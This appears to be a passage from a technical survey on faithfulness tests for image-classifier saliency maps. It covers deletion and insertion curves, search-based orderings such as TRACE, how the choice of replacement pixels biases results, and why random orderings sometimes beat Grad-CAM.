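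The main experiments used the convolutional network ResNet-101 and a vision transformer on ImageNet and a collection of aerial photographs. Adding constants to the maps moved the MAS curves by 20 to 28 on their scale but did not change any of the five existing scores. Random noise gave a less clear-cut result. On ImageNet with ResNet-101, it moved MAS insertion by 14.65 and ordinary insertion by 14.17.

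MAS also ranked methods more consistently from image to image than ordinary deletion did. Walker and colleagues measured this on 5,000 images with Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient that equals 1 when every image gives the same ranking. On ImageNet with ResNet-101, alpha was 0.378 for ordinary deletion and 0.678 for MAS deletion. MAS rankings also changed less when the replacement pixels were switched from black to random values. The rank agreement between the two settings was 0.680 with MAS and 0.369 without it.

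These results establish that MAS responds to magnitudes, but they are weaker evidence that it finds the more faithful map. A score that always favoured sparse maps would also rank methods consistently. Walker and colleagues chose maps with large visual differences for the consistency test, and with ResNet-101 their score regularly ranked the cleanest-looking map first. They treat the speckle as an error, although Smilkov and colleagues had left open whether it is one.

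MAS also makes the additive assumption. In the example with the minimum, masking $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_2$ in that order lowers the score by 1.0, 0.4 and 0. A map with exactly these values has the best deletion curve and no penalty, so it gets the best MAS deletion score. But it gives $x_2$ an importance of zero, which describes the model worse than merely ranking $x_2$ last.

### Searching for the best ordering

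If a higher score means a better explanation, a researcher could skip the attribution method and search directly for the ordering with the highest score. Zhou and Shah did this for a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative. Their measures delete or insert words in the order the map ranks them, and the deletion measure has the same formula as AOPC. They built orderings one word at a time, keeping the 100 most promising partial orderings at each step.

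They optimised the difference between the insertion and deletion results. Their search reached 0.720, compared with 0.649 for the best existing method and 0.006 for random orderings. They worried that the search might exploit the classifier rather than explain it, since a measure tends to become less useful once people optimise for it. They found no strong evidence of this, and the resulting maps also did well on tests with known answers.

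Wang and Wang (2024) applied the idea to photographs in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*. Maps with the same ranking always get the same score, so their method, TRACE, searches over orderings instead of all possible maps. They divided each image into 49 square patches, which still leaves about $6\times10^{62}$ orderings. TRACE starts with a random ordering, swaps two patches and repeats the test. It keeps every swap that improves the score. It also keeps some that make it worse, with a probability that shrinks over time, so that the search doesn't get stuck at an ordering that no single swap can improve. The full search used 5,000 swaps and took about 200 seconds.

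With only 16 patches, Wang and Wang could check how close the search came to the best possible result by trying every set of each size and recording the lowest output for that size. No ordering can fall below those values, and TRACE's orderings almost reached them. At this coarse scale, then, conflicts between the best sets of different sizes had little effect on how low an ordering's outputs could go.

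The main comparison used the difference between the two masking orders, where larger is better. These are results for ResNet-18, with softmax probability as the output and zero as the replacement value:

| Method | Score | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE, full search | 31.69 | 200.6 |
| TRACE, choosing the best patch at each step | 27.09 | 0.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 16.24 | 0.005 |
| RISE | 14.52 | 5.2 |
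| Input gradient | 11.52 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.28 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.21 | 0.006 |

The best existing method got about half of TRACE's score, a much larger gap than in the film reviews, where the search beat the best existing method by 11%. The input gradient also scored higher than gradient times input on all six networks that Wang and Wang tested, the opposite of the result for the linear model. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value gives exact contributions only when the score is linear, so the product has no guaranteed advantage in a deep network.

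Møller and colleagues wanted to optimise the maps without a long search for every image, so their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce them. This network takes the classifier's internal activations and outputs a value for every pixel. Each round of training picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, replaces the rest, and adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the originally predicted class. Because $k$ varies at random, the average probability over many rounds approximates the area under the insertion curve. A hard cut-off between kept and replaced pixels would provide no gradients for training, so the method adds some random noise to the ranking.

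Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others with four classifiers. The score was the insertion area minus the deletion area. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients, and produced a map in 0.004 seconds, compared with 12.8 for RISE. It came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it trailed RISE by 0.139. They suspect it did worse there because the second network, which predicts a map without checking it against the classifier's output, sometimes highlights the wrong area. Ra-NEM's orderings are therefore not close to optimal in the way TRACE's are.

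Møller and colleagues also checked whether the training had merely fitted Ra-NEM to the test. On the ConvNeXt classifier, Ra-NEM kept its lead whether they replaced pixels with noise, zero or a blur, though its score ranged from 0.261 to 0.466. However, the training had used the same three kinds of replacement. They also randomised the classifier's weights, and the maps changed almost completely, with a rank correlation of 0.051 between old and new. They take this as evidence that Ra-NEM has not simply learned to outline objects, but the evidence is weak, because a network that outlined objects using the classifier's internal activations would also fail once those activations became meaningless.

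### Is the best ordering a good explanation?

One defence of these maps is that every point on a TRACE curve is an actual output of the classifier, and that a high rank means only that masking the patch early helps to lower the output. Wang and Wang argue that this makes TRACE faithful and gives its rankings a clearer meaning than ordinary map values have. Møller and colleagues claim only that if people want faithfulness as these curves define it, they should optimise it directly.

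Wang and Wang also show that the orderings can reveal a real fault. They trained one bird classifier on images where water birds almost always appeared over water and land birds over land, and another on an even mixture. Both classified a test image of a water bird over water correctly and with near-certainty. The TRACE ordering for the first classifier highlighted the coastline, and the ordering for the second highlighted the bird's wings. A good explanation should expose this difference, though the demonstration covers only one image.

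The defence is weaker when the search optimises only the usual order, most relevant first. Wang and Wang tested such orderings in reverse, starting with the patches that the search had ranked last. The probability fell quickly again, so those patches were important too. Wang and Wang attribute this to distribution shift, the difference between masked images and the photographs the network learned from. But the example with the minimum behaves the same way without any such shift. Its best order ranks $x_2$ last, yet masking $x_2$ first lowers the score from 1.4 to 0.4.

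Testing both orders and taking the difference, as Wang and Wang recommend, solves the problem in this example by giving the better description the better score. The order $x_1, x_2, x_3$ gives summed scores of 0.8 when the most relevant input goes first and 1.0 when the least relevant goes first, a difference of 0.2. For $x_1, x_3, x_2$, both sums are 0.4, so the difference is zero.

Even then, the best ordering depends on which output the test records. Wang and Wang ran TRACE on ResNet-18 once for the softmax probability and once for the class score before softmax. The ordering from the first run scored higher on probability (31.69 to 24.98), and the ordering from the second scored higher on class score (655 to 494). Each ordering accurately describes how one output responds to masking, so there is no single explanation of the classifier's decision for the search to find.

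An accurate description of the response does not always give the reason for it. In a photograph of a sea snake, the TRACE ordering left a small bump on the ground visible until the last few steps. Wang and Wang suggest that the network may mistake the bump for part of the snake. The curve shows only that the snake class keeps a high probability while the bump is still visible. The network might respond to the bump as it would to a snake, or the bump might matter only in combination with the other remaining patches.

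The gap between Grad-CAM's 16.24 and TRACE's 31.69 is ambiguous in the same way, because two explanations would produce the same curves. Grad-CAM may be missing much of what the classifier uses, or TRACE's lead may come partly from combinations of masked patches that reveal little about how the classifier handles the intact photograph.

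## What replaces the masked pixels

In the small models above, setting an input to zero removed its information and did nothing else. Pixels can't be removed this way from a convolutional network's input, because the network slides its filters across the whole grid and every position must hold a number. Whoever runs the test must therefore choose numbers to replace the masked pixels. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found no clear justification for any of the usual choices.

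### Two reasons for the output to fall

A photograph with black squares masked out looks unlike anything in ImageNet. This mismatch between masked images and training images is called **distribution shift**. Training optimizes the network for correct outputs on ordinary photographs but doesn't directly constrain its outputs on masked ones. When the output falls, either the lost information or the unfamiliar image may be the cause, and Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that the curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

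*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) describes a network that recognised a freight car with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch reduced the probability to 0.391. Greying out irregular pieces of the background, with the car still present, reduced it to 0.003. The background is unlikely to have held more evidence for a freight car than the car did.

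Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and ran the images through ResNet-50, a convolutional network. When they blacked out a random half of each image, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because the network was recognising the grid of black squares. Its predictions also changed quickly when they blacked out the least relevant patches first, which the loss of information can't easily explain. They call this effect missingness bias. They found much the same when they replaced the black with the mean colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel.

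The distribution shift caused by masking can change the ranking of attribution methods, rather than lowering every curve equally. Each map masks a different pattern of pixels, and a network may react more strongly to some patterns than to others, for example to scattered dots versus connected patches. If the network reacts strongly to any masking, there is also less output left in which the maps can differ.

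### Black, and the dark object

A pixel is black when all three colour channels are at their lowest value. Many classifiers subtract the mean colour from an image before processing it, and a pixel set to zero after that step is grey rather than black, as in Agarwal and Nguyen's experiments. Two papers that both report "zero replacement" may therefore have used different colours.

Black is also a colour that real objects have. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a reference image of zeros "often pathological" for this reason. Take a classifier that detects a dark ball by its contrast with a bright background, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white:

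$$S = 10\,(\text{background} - \text{ball})$$

The ball has a brightness of 0.05 and the background 0.95, so the score is 9.

| Replacement value | Score with the ball masked | Score with the background masked |
|---|---|---|
| Black, 0 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| Mid-grey, 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| White, 1 | −0.5 | 9.5 |

Because the ball is already dark, painting it black barely changes the image, and the classifier's score rises slightly. A map that ranks the ball first gets an AOPC of 2.8 under black replacement, and one that ranks the background first gets 6.2. White replacement reverses their order, although the classifier and the photograph are the same. Grey replacement gives neither map an advantage here only because grey is midway in brightness between the ball and the background. It would barely change a mid-grey object, just as black barely changes the dark ball.

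The score in this example is linear, so the problem comes entirely from the replacement. In general, if a pixel has weight $w_i$ and value $x_i$, replacing it with $r_i$ lowers a linear score by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. Integrated Gradients assigns exactly that amount to the pixel when the method's reference image equals the replacement. So for a linear model, the map that does best on the test is the one that represents absent pixels with the same values the test uses.

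That agreement can hide a fault. Sturmfels and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients with a black reference does not highlight the black parts of a killer whale. A deletion test that replaces pixels with black also changes those parts very little, so it tends to miss the omission. It may still detect some effect in a deep network, because a flat black area also removes the whale's shading and texture.

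### Grey, noise and blur

The mean colour is the average of each colour channel over the whole dataset, which for ImageNet is a grey. It is closer to typical brightness than black is, but filling a region with it leaves a flat silhouette with sharp edges. To measure how much such a silhouette reveals, Agarwal and Nguyen cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs, filled the holes in four ways and tested whether the classifier Inception-v3 could identify the species.

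| Filling | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None, original photograph | 92.3% |
| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting, a realistic guess at the background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

With a thousand classes, 13.3% is high for a grey cut-out, and the shape of the hole and the habitat around it must account for most of it. Realistic filling left 8.9%, some of which presumably came from legitimate clues in the background. Noise may have gone lower by disrupting the network's use of what was still visible, so its low figure doesn't show that it is the best way to remove the masked content.

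A test can replace a pixel with a random value, as Samek and colleagues did, or add a random amount to its existing value. For a linear score, replacing pixels with uniform noise between 0 and 1 has the same average effect as replacing them with grey, because the noise averages 0.5. Adding that noise instead changes the score by half the pixel's weight on average, whatever the pixel's original value. *Back to the Baseline* uses this to show that the best saliency methods for a single linear model can depend on how the test changes the pixels. It proves that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion maps do best under zero replacement, while the input gradient and SmoothGrad do best under added noise. In the added-noise case, however, noise that can only brighten a pixel raises the score wherever the weight is positive, so the score falls fastest when the test starts with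 the most negative weights.

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. This produces no hard edges, and Jain and colleagues found less missingness bias with it than with a fixed colour. However, blurring leaves evidence in coarse shapes and colours. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire images, the target class kept an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 by chance. A deletion curve that ends at 0.32 does not measure the effect of removing this remaining evidence.

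Blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so a test that masks pixels this way should favour maps that mark edges and fine texture. Sturmfels and colleagues describe that bias in Integrated Gradients maps that use a blurred image as the reference. These maps also did well in their ablation test on 1,000 images, especially when the test masked pixels by blurring.

### Filling the hole with a plausible guess

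Inpainting estimates the hidden pixels from the visible ones. Simple algorithms spread nearby colours into the hole, while generative models trained on many photographs can fill it with plausible content, such as a branch where the bird was. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, names inpainting and blurring as good candidates for erasing information but notes that the field has not settled on a standard. The case for inpainting is that it addresses distribution shift directly. If the filled image looks like an ordinary photograph, it is closer to the images the classifier was trained on, and a fall in the output more probably reflects the lost information.

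There is also a theoretical argument. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, define the output for a partly hidden image as an average over possible fillings:

$$f(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim q}\big[f(x_S, X)\big]$$

Here $x_S$ is the visible part and $X$ is the filling, drawn from the distribution $q$. An ideal inpainter draws $X$ from the distribution of hidden pixels given the visible ones. If the classifier's outputs are the true class probabilities, averaging them over $X$ gives exactly the probability of the class given the visible pixels. The alternative is to draw $X$ independently of the visible part, for instance from another photograph, which produces images whose two parts are inconsistent.

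But good inpainting can restore the evidence that masking removed. *Back to the Baseline* uses the well-known example of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. A faithful map ranks the snow first. When the test masks that snow, the inpainter fills the gap with more snow to match the surroundings, so the output doesn't change and the faithful map fails. If a map wrongly ranks the dog first, the inpainter covers the dog with snow too, which adds to the evidence the classifier relies on. *Back to the Baseline* concludes that inpainting suits only classifiers that ignore the background, and a fair test can't assume that in advance.

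Averaging the classifier's output over plausible fillings of the masked pixels measures how much the visible pixels reveal about the class, whereas a saliency map is supposed to show which pixels the classifier used. The hidden patch of snow was redundant, since it could be predicted from the rest of the image, but a classifier can still use pixels that are predictable from their neighbours.

Inpainters can also create false evidence. When Agarwal and Nguyen had the inpainter DeepFill-v1 fill in everything except the bird in 50 photographs, it added feathers and beaks to the background. If a map ranks the bird highly, masking the least relevant pixels first eventually leaves mostly the bird, and feathers added by the inpainter could then keep the score high. Generated content may also belong to another class and pull the prediction towards it. Blücher and colleagues suggest averaging over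 several fillings, but this multiplies the computation, which is already heavy for diffusion models, the best inpainters in their comparison.

Realistic filling can still produce odd curves. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with a simple inpainting algorithm chosen to avoid visual artefacts. The output fell fastest at first for Integrated Gradients, then stalled. The review links this pattern to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly in ways that fool a classifier.

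### Changing only the replacement

Blücher and colleagues give the clearest example of the replacement changing how attribution methods rank. They compared three methods by masking the most relevant regions first. When patches from a random training photograph filled the masked regions, Integrated Gradients ranked first, LRP second and the input gradient third. When a diffusion model filled them, LRP ranked first, the input gradient second and Integrated Gradients last. Masking the least relevant regions first, again with the diffusion model, moved Integrated Gradients from last place to first.

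Blücher and colleagues' wider experiment used 100 ImageNet images and 40 set-ups, which combined five replacement strategies, four region counts and two versions of ResNet-50. It produced 17 different rankings of the saliency methods when the most relevant regions were masked first, and 23 when the least relevant were masked first. The replacement strategy was not the only cause of these differences, since the region count and the network also varied. To compare the effect of each choice, they masked regions at random and measured how much of the original class's probability remained. Changing the replacement changed this figure by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions.

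A replacement counts as reliable if the class probability stays high after the patches are replaced, and the diffusion model scored highest. Patches from training photographs did badly even though every pixel in them was real, probably because they contradicted the rest of the scene. But the measure doesn't distinguish a replacement that avoids disturbing the network from one that restores the evidence. An inpainter that repainted every patch perfectly would get the best possible score but make pixel flipping useless, because no evidence would be removed.

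*Back to the Baseline* varied the replacement on its own and over a wider range. It tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet images and 11 replacements, including noise, fixed colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and images with some frequencies removed. The methods' ranking on the deletion test depended heavily on the replacement, both for ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer.

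Insertion gave a much steadier ranking, but *Back to the Baseline* gives reasons to distrust it. Because the test starts from a fully masked image, about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, as measured by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. The fully masked image also isn't a neutral starting point, since the network confidently assigned it a class for most of the replacements.

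Existing replacements that removed more information also took the image further from the training data. This trade-off may come partly from how removal is measured. *Back to the Baseline* measures it by the drop in class scores before softmax, and an unfamiliar image can lower those scores without any loss of information.

The paper proposes computing a separate replacement for each network. An optimiser adjusts an image until the values entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that the layer has no basis for choosing a class. The resulting images differ greatly between networks, which suggests that no single colour is neutral for all of them. These images gave a better trade-off than the existing replacements. However, a piece of such an image may still provide evidence for a class when the test pastes it into a photograph, even if the whole image does not.

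Attribution methods that mask parts of the image score higher when the test masks in the same way. Blücher and colleagues computed maps from Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of visible regions. In a test that replaced masked pixels using a simple inpainting algorithm, maps computed with the same algorithm scored 0.47, maps computed with the mean colour scored 0.40, and LRP, which masks nothing, scored 0.35. Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that even the mismatched maps beat LRP, but that lead of 0.05 is smaller than the 0.07 gained by matching the test's replacement.

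With this much freedom, a researcher can pick the setting that makes a new method look best. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* treats this as an attack on the evaluation and shows, on several datasets and models, that seemingly harmless changes to a test's settings can substantially change its results. It recommends ranking methods over many settings instead of one.

### Transformers can leave patches out

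A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token, which also records the patch's position. The later layers don't require a fixed number of tokens, so the user can mask a patch by deleting its token before those layers, without choosing a replacement value.

Jain and colleagues compared this procedure on ViT-S, a small vision transformer, with black patches on ResNet-50. With a quarter of the image masked, ResNet-50's new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class. ViT-S often kept its prediction, and when the prediction changed, it tended to be a related class. In one example, ResNet-50 classified a flatworm as a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, while ViT-S at worst classified it as a sea slug.

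The difference also affected the evaluation of maps. Jain and colleagues used LIME, which masks random combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the outputs. They tested each network with its own LIME map, a map from a second copy of the same network, a map from the other type of network and a random map. On ResNet-50, masking by any of the four maps changed the predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the network's own map did best, the second copy's map came next, and the other two had little effect. A working test should produce this order, because a map made for a different network should explain this one less well.

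The architecture accounts for only part of the improvement. ViT-S degraded much less than ResNet-50 even with black patches, and dropping the tokens helped further. Training matters too, since ResNet-50 improved when Jain and colleagues trained it on images with half the patches blacked out. Blücher and colleagues later found that a ResNet-50 trained with heavy image alterations stayed confident of the right class under extensive grey masking, while the standard ResNet-50 did not. They also found that dropping tokens in a vision transformer gave results close to those of diffusion inpainting. Because the two procedures have little in common, this agreement is some evidence for both.

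*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares replacements on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. One option, attention masking, stops the network from using a patch at all, which serves the same purpose as dropping its token. The table gives the area under the deletion curve on 116 test samples, and lower values are better. Gradient attention rollout combines a transformer's attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

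| Map | "Black" | Darkest value in the scan | "White" | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With "black" replacement, the methods are almost indistinguishable from a random map, and HiResCAM is nominally worse than one. Attention masking clearly separates them from random. The two leading methods swap ranks between columns, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the swaps are weak evidence of a change in ranking. The "black" value was also far below anything in the test scans. Using the darkest value in each scan instead separated Grad-CAM from random almost as well as attention masking did. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, and Poolpol and colleagues leave open whether the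 ranking would hold for a stronger one.

Dropping patches also has limits. It removes whole patches, so the test can't check how a map ranks the pixels inside one. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so the network could in principle still detect the outline of the hole, and a bird-shaped hole may reveal that the image showed a bird. A standard vision transformer has also trained only on complete sets of patches. To address this last concern, Jain and colleagues trained a second ViT-S with half the patches missing, and it responded to masking in largely the same way as the original.

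## When a random ordering matches or beats a gradient-based map

Researchers mask pixels in a random order and compare the resulting curve with the curves for saliency maps. This checks how much a classifier reacts to the pattern that masking leaves rather than the content it hides. In several experiments, the random ordering lowered the classifier's output at least as fast as an established attribution method.

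### What the control should show

A random ordering doesn't depend on the image or the classifier, so it can't explain what the classifier did. If masking only removed each pixel's contribution, and contributions added up, then masking 18% of the pixels at random would, on average, move the class score 18% of the way to its value for the blank image. A map that ranks the important pixels first should lower the score faster.

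Anyone who offers a map as an explanation claims that it contains some information about the classifier, so by the logic of the test the map should beat a random ordering. It is possible to score below random, as the reversed ranking did in the four-pixel example. A single random ordering can score well by chance, so the comparison needs an average over many orderings or many images.

A map that scores worse than a random ordering isn't necessarily wrong, even when masking has no side effects. On the small models discussed earlier, the input gradient and the Shapley–Shubik ranking both scored below chance, although neither misdescribed its model. In photographs, a random ordering is also not a good control for a Grad-CAM map, because it differs from the map in two respects instead of one. It contains no information about the classifier, and it masks scattered pixels where Grad-CAM masks connected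 patches.

### Below chance on one dataset

Samek and colleagues included random orderings in their 2015 comparison and plotted each method's AOPC relative to them. LRP and DeConvNet beat the random orderings on all three photograph collections. The input gradient was clearly better than random on MIT Places, at least over the first regions masked, but its curve lay below the random one on SUN397. Both are collections of scenes, and the same network, trained on MIT Places, classified both.

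Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the SUN397 photographs, which came from a different collection than the network's training images and so lay further from them. They argue that training had therefore done little to shape the network's behaviour close to these photographs, and a derivative measures only that local behaviour. LRP and DeConvNet suffered less, they argue, because their maps depend less on local variation.

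This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately, and the two collections may differ in ways other than their distance from the training data. The gradient maps also discarded the sign of each derivative, so a region with evidence against the predicted class could rank as high as one with evidence for it. Masking a region with evidence against the class early can raise the score for that class. But this weakness would have affected both collections, so it can't alone explain why the gradient did worse on only one.

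Samek and colleagues also found that every method's curve lay much closer to random on the scene photographs of SUN397 and MIT Places than on ImageNet. They suggested that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere. If nearly every region supports the class "kitchen", a good ranking gains little over a random one, and a mediocre ranking can easily do worse.

Every ordering, including the random ones, masked the same non-overlapping squares of 9 by 9 pixels, so this result cannot have come from random orderings masking scattered single pixels. Samek and colleagues also thought the gradient maps on SUN397 looked close to random, whereas LRP and DeConvNet picked out some structure in the scenes. The most straightforward reading is that the gradient maps were poor, at least if a map is supposed to show where the evidence was.

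### Edges around every missing pixel

In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) introduced FullGrad, which combines gradient times input with maps from the network's intermediate layers. They first evaluated it in the usual way, by blacking out the individual pixels ranked most salient in ImageNet photographs and recording the output of VGG-16. For several attribution methods, masking these pixels changed the output about as much as masking random ones.

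Srinivas and Fleuret blamed the black pixels, each of which creates a sharp edge where the photograph had none. A random ordering creates many unconnected edges all over the image, and these easily confuse the network. The test then can't distinguish a method that locates the evidence from one that merely creates many edges. Srinivas and Fleuret report this finding only in words, without figures or a list of the methods concerned, so it is weaker evidence than their main experiments. They add that the same effect appears in Samek and colleagues' results, but this is true of the input gradient at most.

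To fix this, they blacked out a growing share of the pixels, starting with the least salient, and measured the absolute change in the top class's output as a fraction of its original value. A smaller change now counted as better. They kept random masking as a control to show how much change the edges alone might produce.

When the most salient pixels are removed first, a method scores well if the output drops, which both lost evidence and artificial edges tend to cause. Removing the least salient pixels first rewards a method for changing the output little, so artificial edges count against it. In that test on ImageNet, FullGrad changed the output less than Grad-CAM, the input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did.

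Srinivas and Fleuret claim only that the reversed test partially separates the edges created by masking from the evidence. A map with broad smooth areas also produces broad smooth masks at the bottom of its ranking, with fewer edges than those from a speckled map. The reversed test should therefore favour smooth maps for the same reason that the original test favours speckled ones. FullGrad, like Grad-CAM, enlarges its intermediate maps by interpolation, so some of its lead may come from smoothness.

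The reversed test also differs in that it measures whether the lowest-ranked pixels are unimportant. A map can identify those pixels correctly and still put the highest-ranked pixels in the wrong order.

Srinivas and Fleuret also ran the reversed test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and give the average fractional changes:

| Share of pixels masked, least salient first | Random | Input gradient | Integrated Gradients | FullGrad |
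|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Random masking came last at every level, as a control should. But the exact zero for Integrated Gradients is suspicious. Most of an MNIST image is black background, and Integrated Gradients with a black reference assigns zero to every black pixel. These pixels rank lowest, so the test paints them black, which leaves the image unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret similarly suggest that images made of black and white pixels suit Integrated Gradients when the replacement is black. The good separation on digits therefore doesn't show that the reversed test works on photographs.

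Other researchers soon adopted the reversed order. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) used it in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* on small images from CIFAR-10, photographs of birds and ImageNet. They cited Srinivas and Fleuret's finding about random masking as their reason but did not repeat the experiment, so their paper does not independently confirm the effect.

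### Random pixels against Grad-CAM

Wang and Wang demonstrated this effect in a 2022 study using VGG-16 and the ImageNet validation photographs. They masked individual pixels in order from the highest map value to the lowest. Random masking lowered both the accuracy and the class score faster than masking by Grad-CAM did. Interpreted in the usual way, this result would mean that randomly chosen pixels matter more to the network than those Grad-CAM selects.

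In the full comparison, Wang and Wang recorded the class score before softmax and included five other methods: the input gradient, DeConvNet, guided backpropagation, excitation backpropagation and a linear approximation. Excitation backpropagation sends a signal from the class back through only the network's positive weights. They replaced masked pixels with zeros in one run and with random noise in another. In both runs, random masking did surprisingly well at the start, but its advantage faded as more pixels were masked.

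Among the real methods, the input gradient, DeConvNet and guided backpropagation always beat Grad-CAM, excitation backpropagation and the linear approximation. The highest-ranked pixels of the first three are isolated dots, as in a random ordering, while those of the other three are next to each other. The first three have little else in common with a random ordering, and Wang and Wang concluded that the texture of the mask had a large effect on the score.

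Greater faithfulness can't explain why random masking beat Grad-CAM. It might explain why the input gradient did, since Grad-CAM's map is coarse and a finer map could locate the evidence more precisely.

### Why isolated pixels do so much damage

Wang and Wang call the scattering of masked pixels **pixel isolation**. Counting the windows that a network's filters cover helps show how much it can matter. Each filter in the first layer of VGG-16 covers a window of 3 by 3 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 222 × 222 = 49,284 windows, leaving aside the border.

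Suppose the test masks 9,000 pixels, or 17.9% of the image, which is the number in Wang and Wang's illustrations. If these pixels are random, a window escapes only when all nine of its pixels do. The probability of that is about

$$\left(1-\frac{9{,}000}{50{,}176}\right)^9 \approx 0.17$$

Random masking therefore touches about 83% of the windows. A single 95 × 95 pixel square has almost the same area but touches only 97 × 97 windows, or 19% of the total.

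The difference is larger still for windows that contain both masked and original pixels, which is where artificial edges appear. Most of the windows that touch the square lie entirely inside it, so they contain a single colour if the replacement is constant. Only 760 windows, about 1.5% of the total, straddle its border. With random dots, practically all of the 83% are mixed. The dots therefore create false edges at more than fifty times as many filter positions as the square, although both masks hide the same number of pixels.

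Random masking also tends to remove little content for the amount of disturbance it causes. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually resemble each other, so a person can guess a missing dot from its surroundings and will easily recognise an image with 18% of its pixels missing at random. A missing square of the same area may hide an animal's head.

These counts measure how many filter positions the mask reaches, not how strongly the class score responds. Later layers could average the dots out or amplify them. Some of the damage is also a real loss of evidence rather than an artefact. If a network recognises a leopard by its fur, black dots that break up the texture would remove evidence across the whole animal.

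By the same arithmetic, Samek and colleagues' 100 squares would touch about a quarter of the windows if no two squares adjoined, and about a sixth if they formed one block. Different orderings therefore disturb fairly similar numbers of windows. This supports the earlier conclusion that the random ordering is a much fairer control there than in a test that masks single pixels.

### Scattering pixels inside Grad-CAM's region

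Wang and Wang then tried to separate the effect of the masked pixels' location from the effect of their isolation. They took the $N$ pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and masked $n$ of them at random. This is ordinary random masking when $N$ covers the whole image, and it gives the same mask as Grad-CAM when $n$ reaches $N$. They varied $N$ from 15,000 to 30,000 pixels and, for each value, increased $n$ from zero to $N$.

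All these hybrid orderings lowered the output faster than either of their ingredients. Each comparison isolates one cause, though only roughly.

The hybrid masks pixels from the same region as Grad-CAM, but it scatters them and follows Grad-CAM's ranking less closely. Wang and Wang prove that when $n$ pixels are masked from a region of $N$, on average a share $n/N$ of the hybrid's pixels are among Grad-CAM's top $n$. With 9,000 pixels masked from a region of 18,000, that share is only half. If only the map's ranking mattered, and the ranking were good, the hybrid should have done worse, so its advantage most likely comes from the isolation of its masked pixels.

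The hybrid and the ordinary random ordering both scatter their pixels, but the hybrid keeps them within the region that Grad-CAM marks, so it reaches fewer filter windows. If the region of 18,000 pixels is a rough square, 9,000 pixels scattered inside it touch about 37% of all windows, compared with 83% when they are spread over the whole image. The hybrid still lowered the output faster, so disturbance alone can't explain its lead over random masking. The region must have contained pixels that mattered more than average to the network, so the Grad-CAM map did contain information even though it did worse than a random ordering.

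The gap between the hybrid and Grad-CAM was widest when roughly half the region had been masked. Isolation would produce this pattern. If a share $p$ of the region is masked, a window inside it is mixed unless all nine of its pixels are masked or none are, so the share of mixed windows is

$$1-p^9-(1-p)^9$$

This comes to 61% when a tenth of the region is masked, 99.6% when half is masked and 61% again at nine tenths. However, the position of the widest gap is only mild support, because the two masks are identical at the start and end, and any cause would have to produce its largest gap somewhere in between.

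Wang and Wang acknowledge that they could not change one factor while holding the others fixed. Moving the dots into Grad-CAM's region changes their density as well as their location. The experiment also lacks a comparison with dots scattered in a central square, which might also have beaten dots spread over the whole image because objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the centre. The experiment shows that Grad-CAM's region matters more than an average part of the photograph, but not that it matters more than a central region chosen without a saliency map.

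### The same failure on newer networks

Later studies found that random maps still do well on vision transformers. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, tested ten attribution methods and a random map on three transformers, using ImageNet and two collections of small images. They replaced pixels with the image's mean colour in steps of 10% and computed several standard scores, including AOPC and the area under the accuracy curve. The random map scored about as well as the real methods, and in some comparisons it beat methods designed for transformers.

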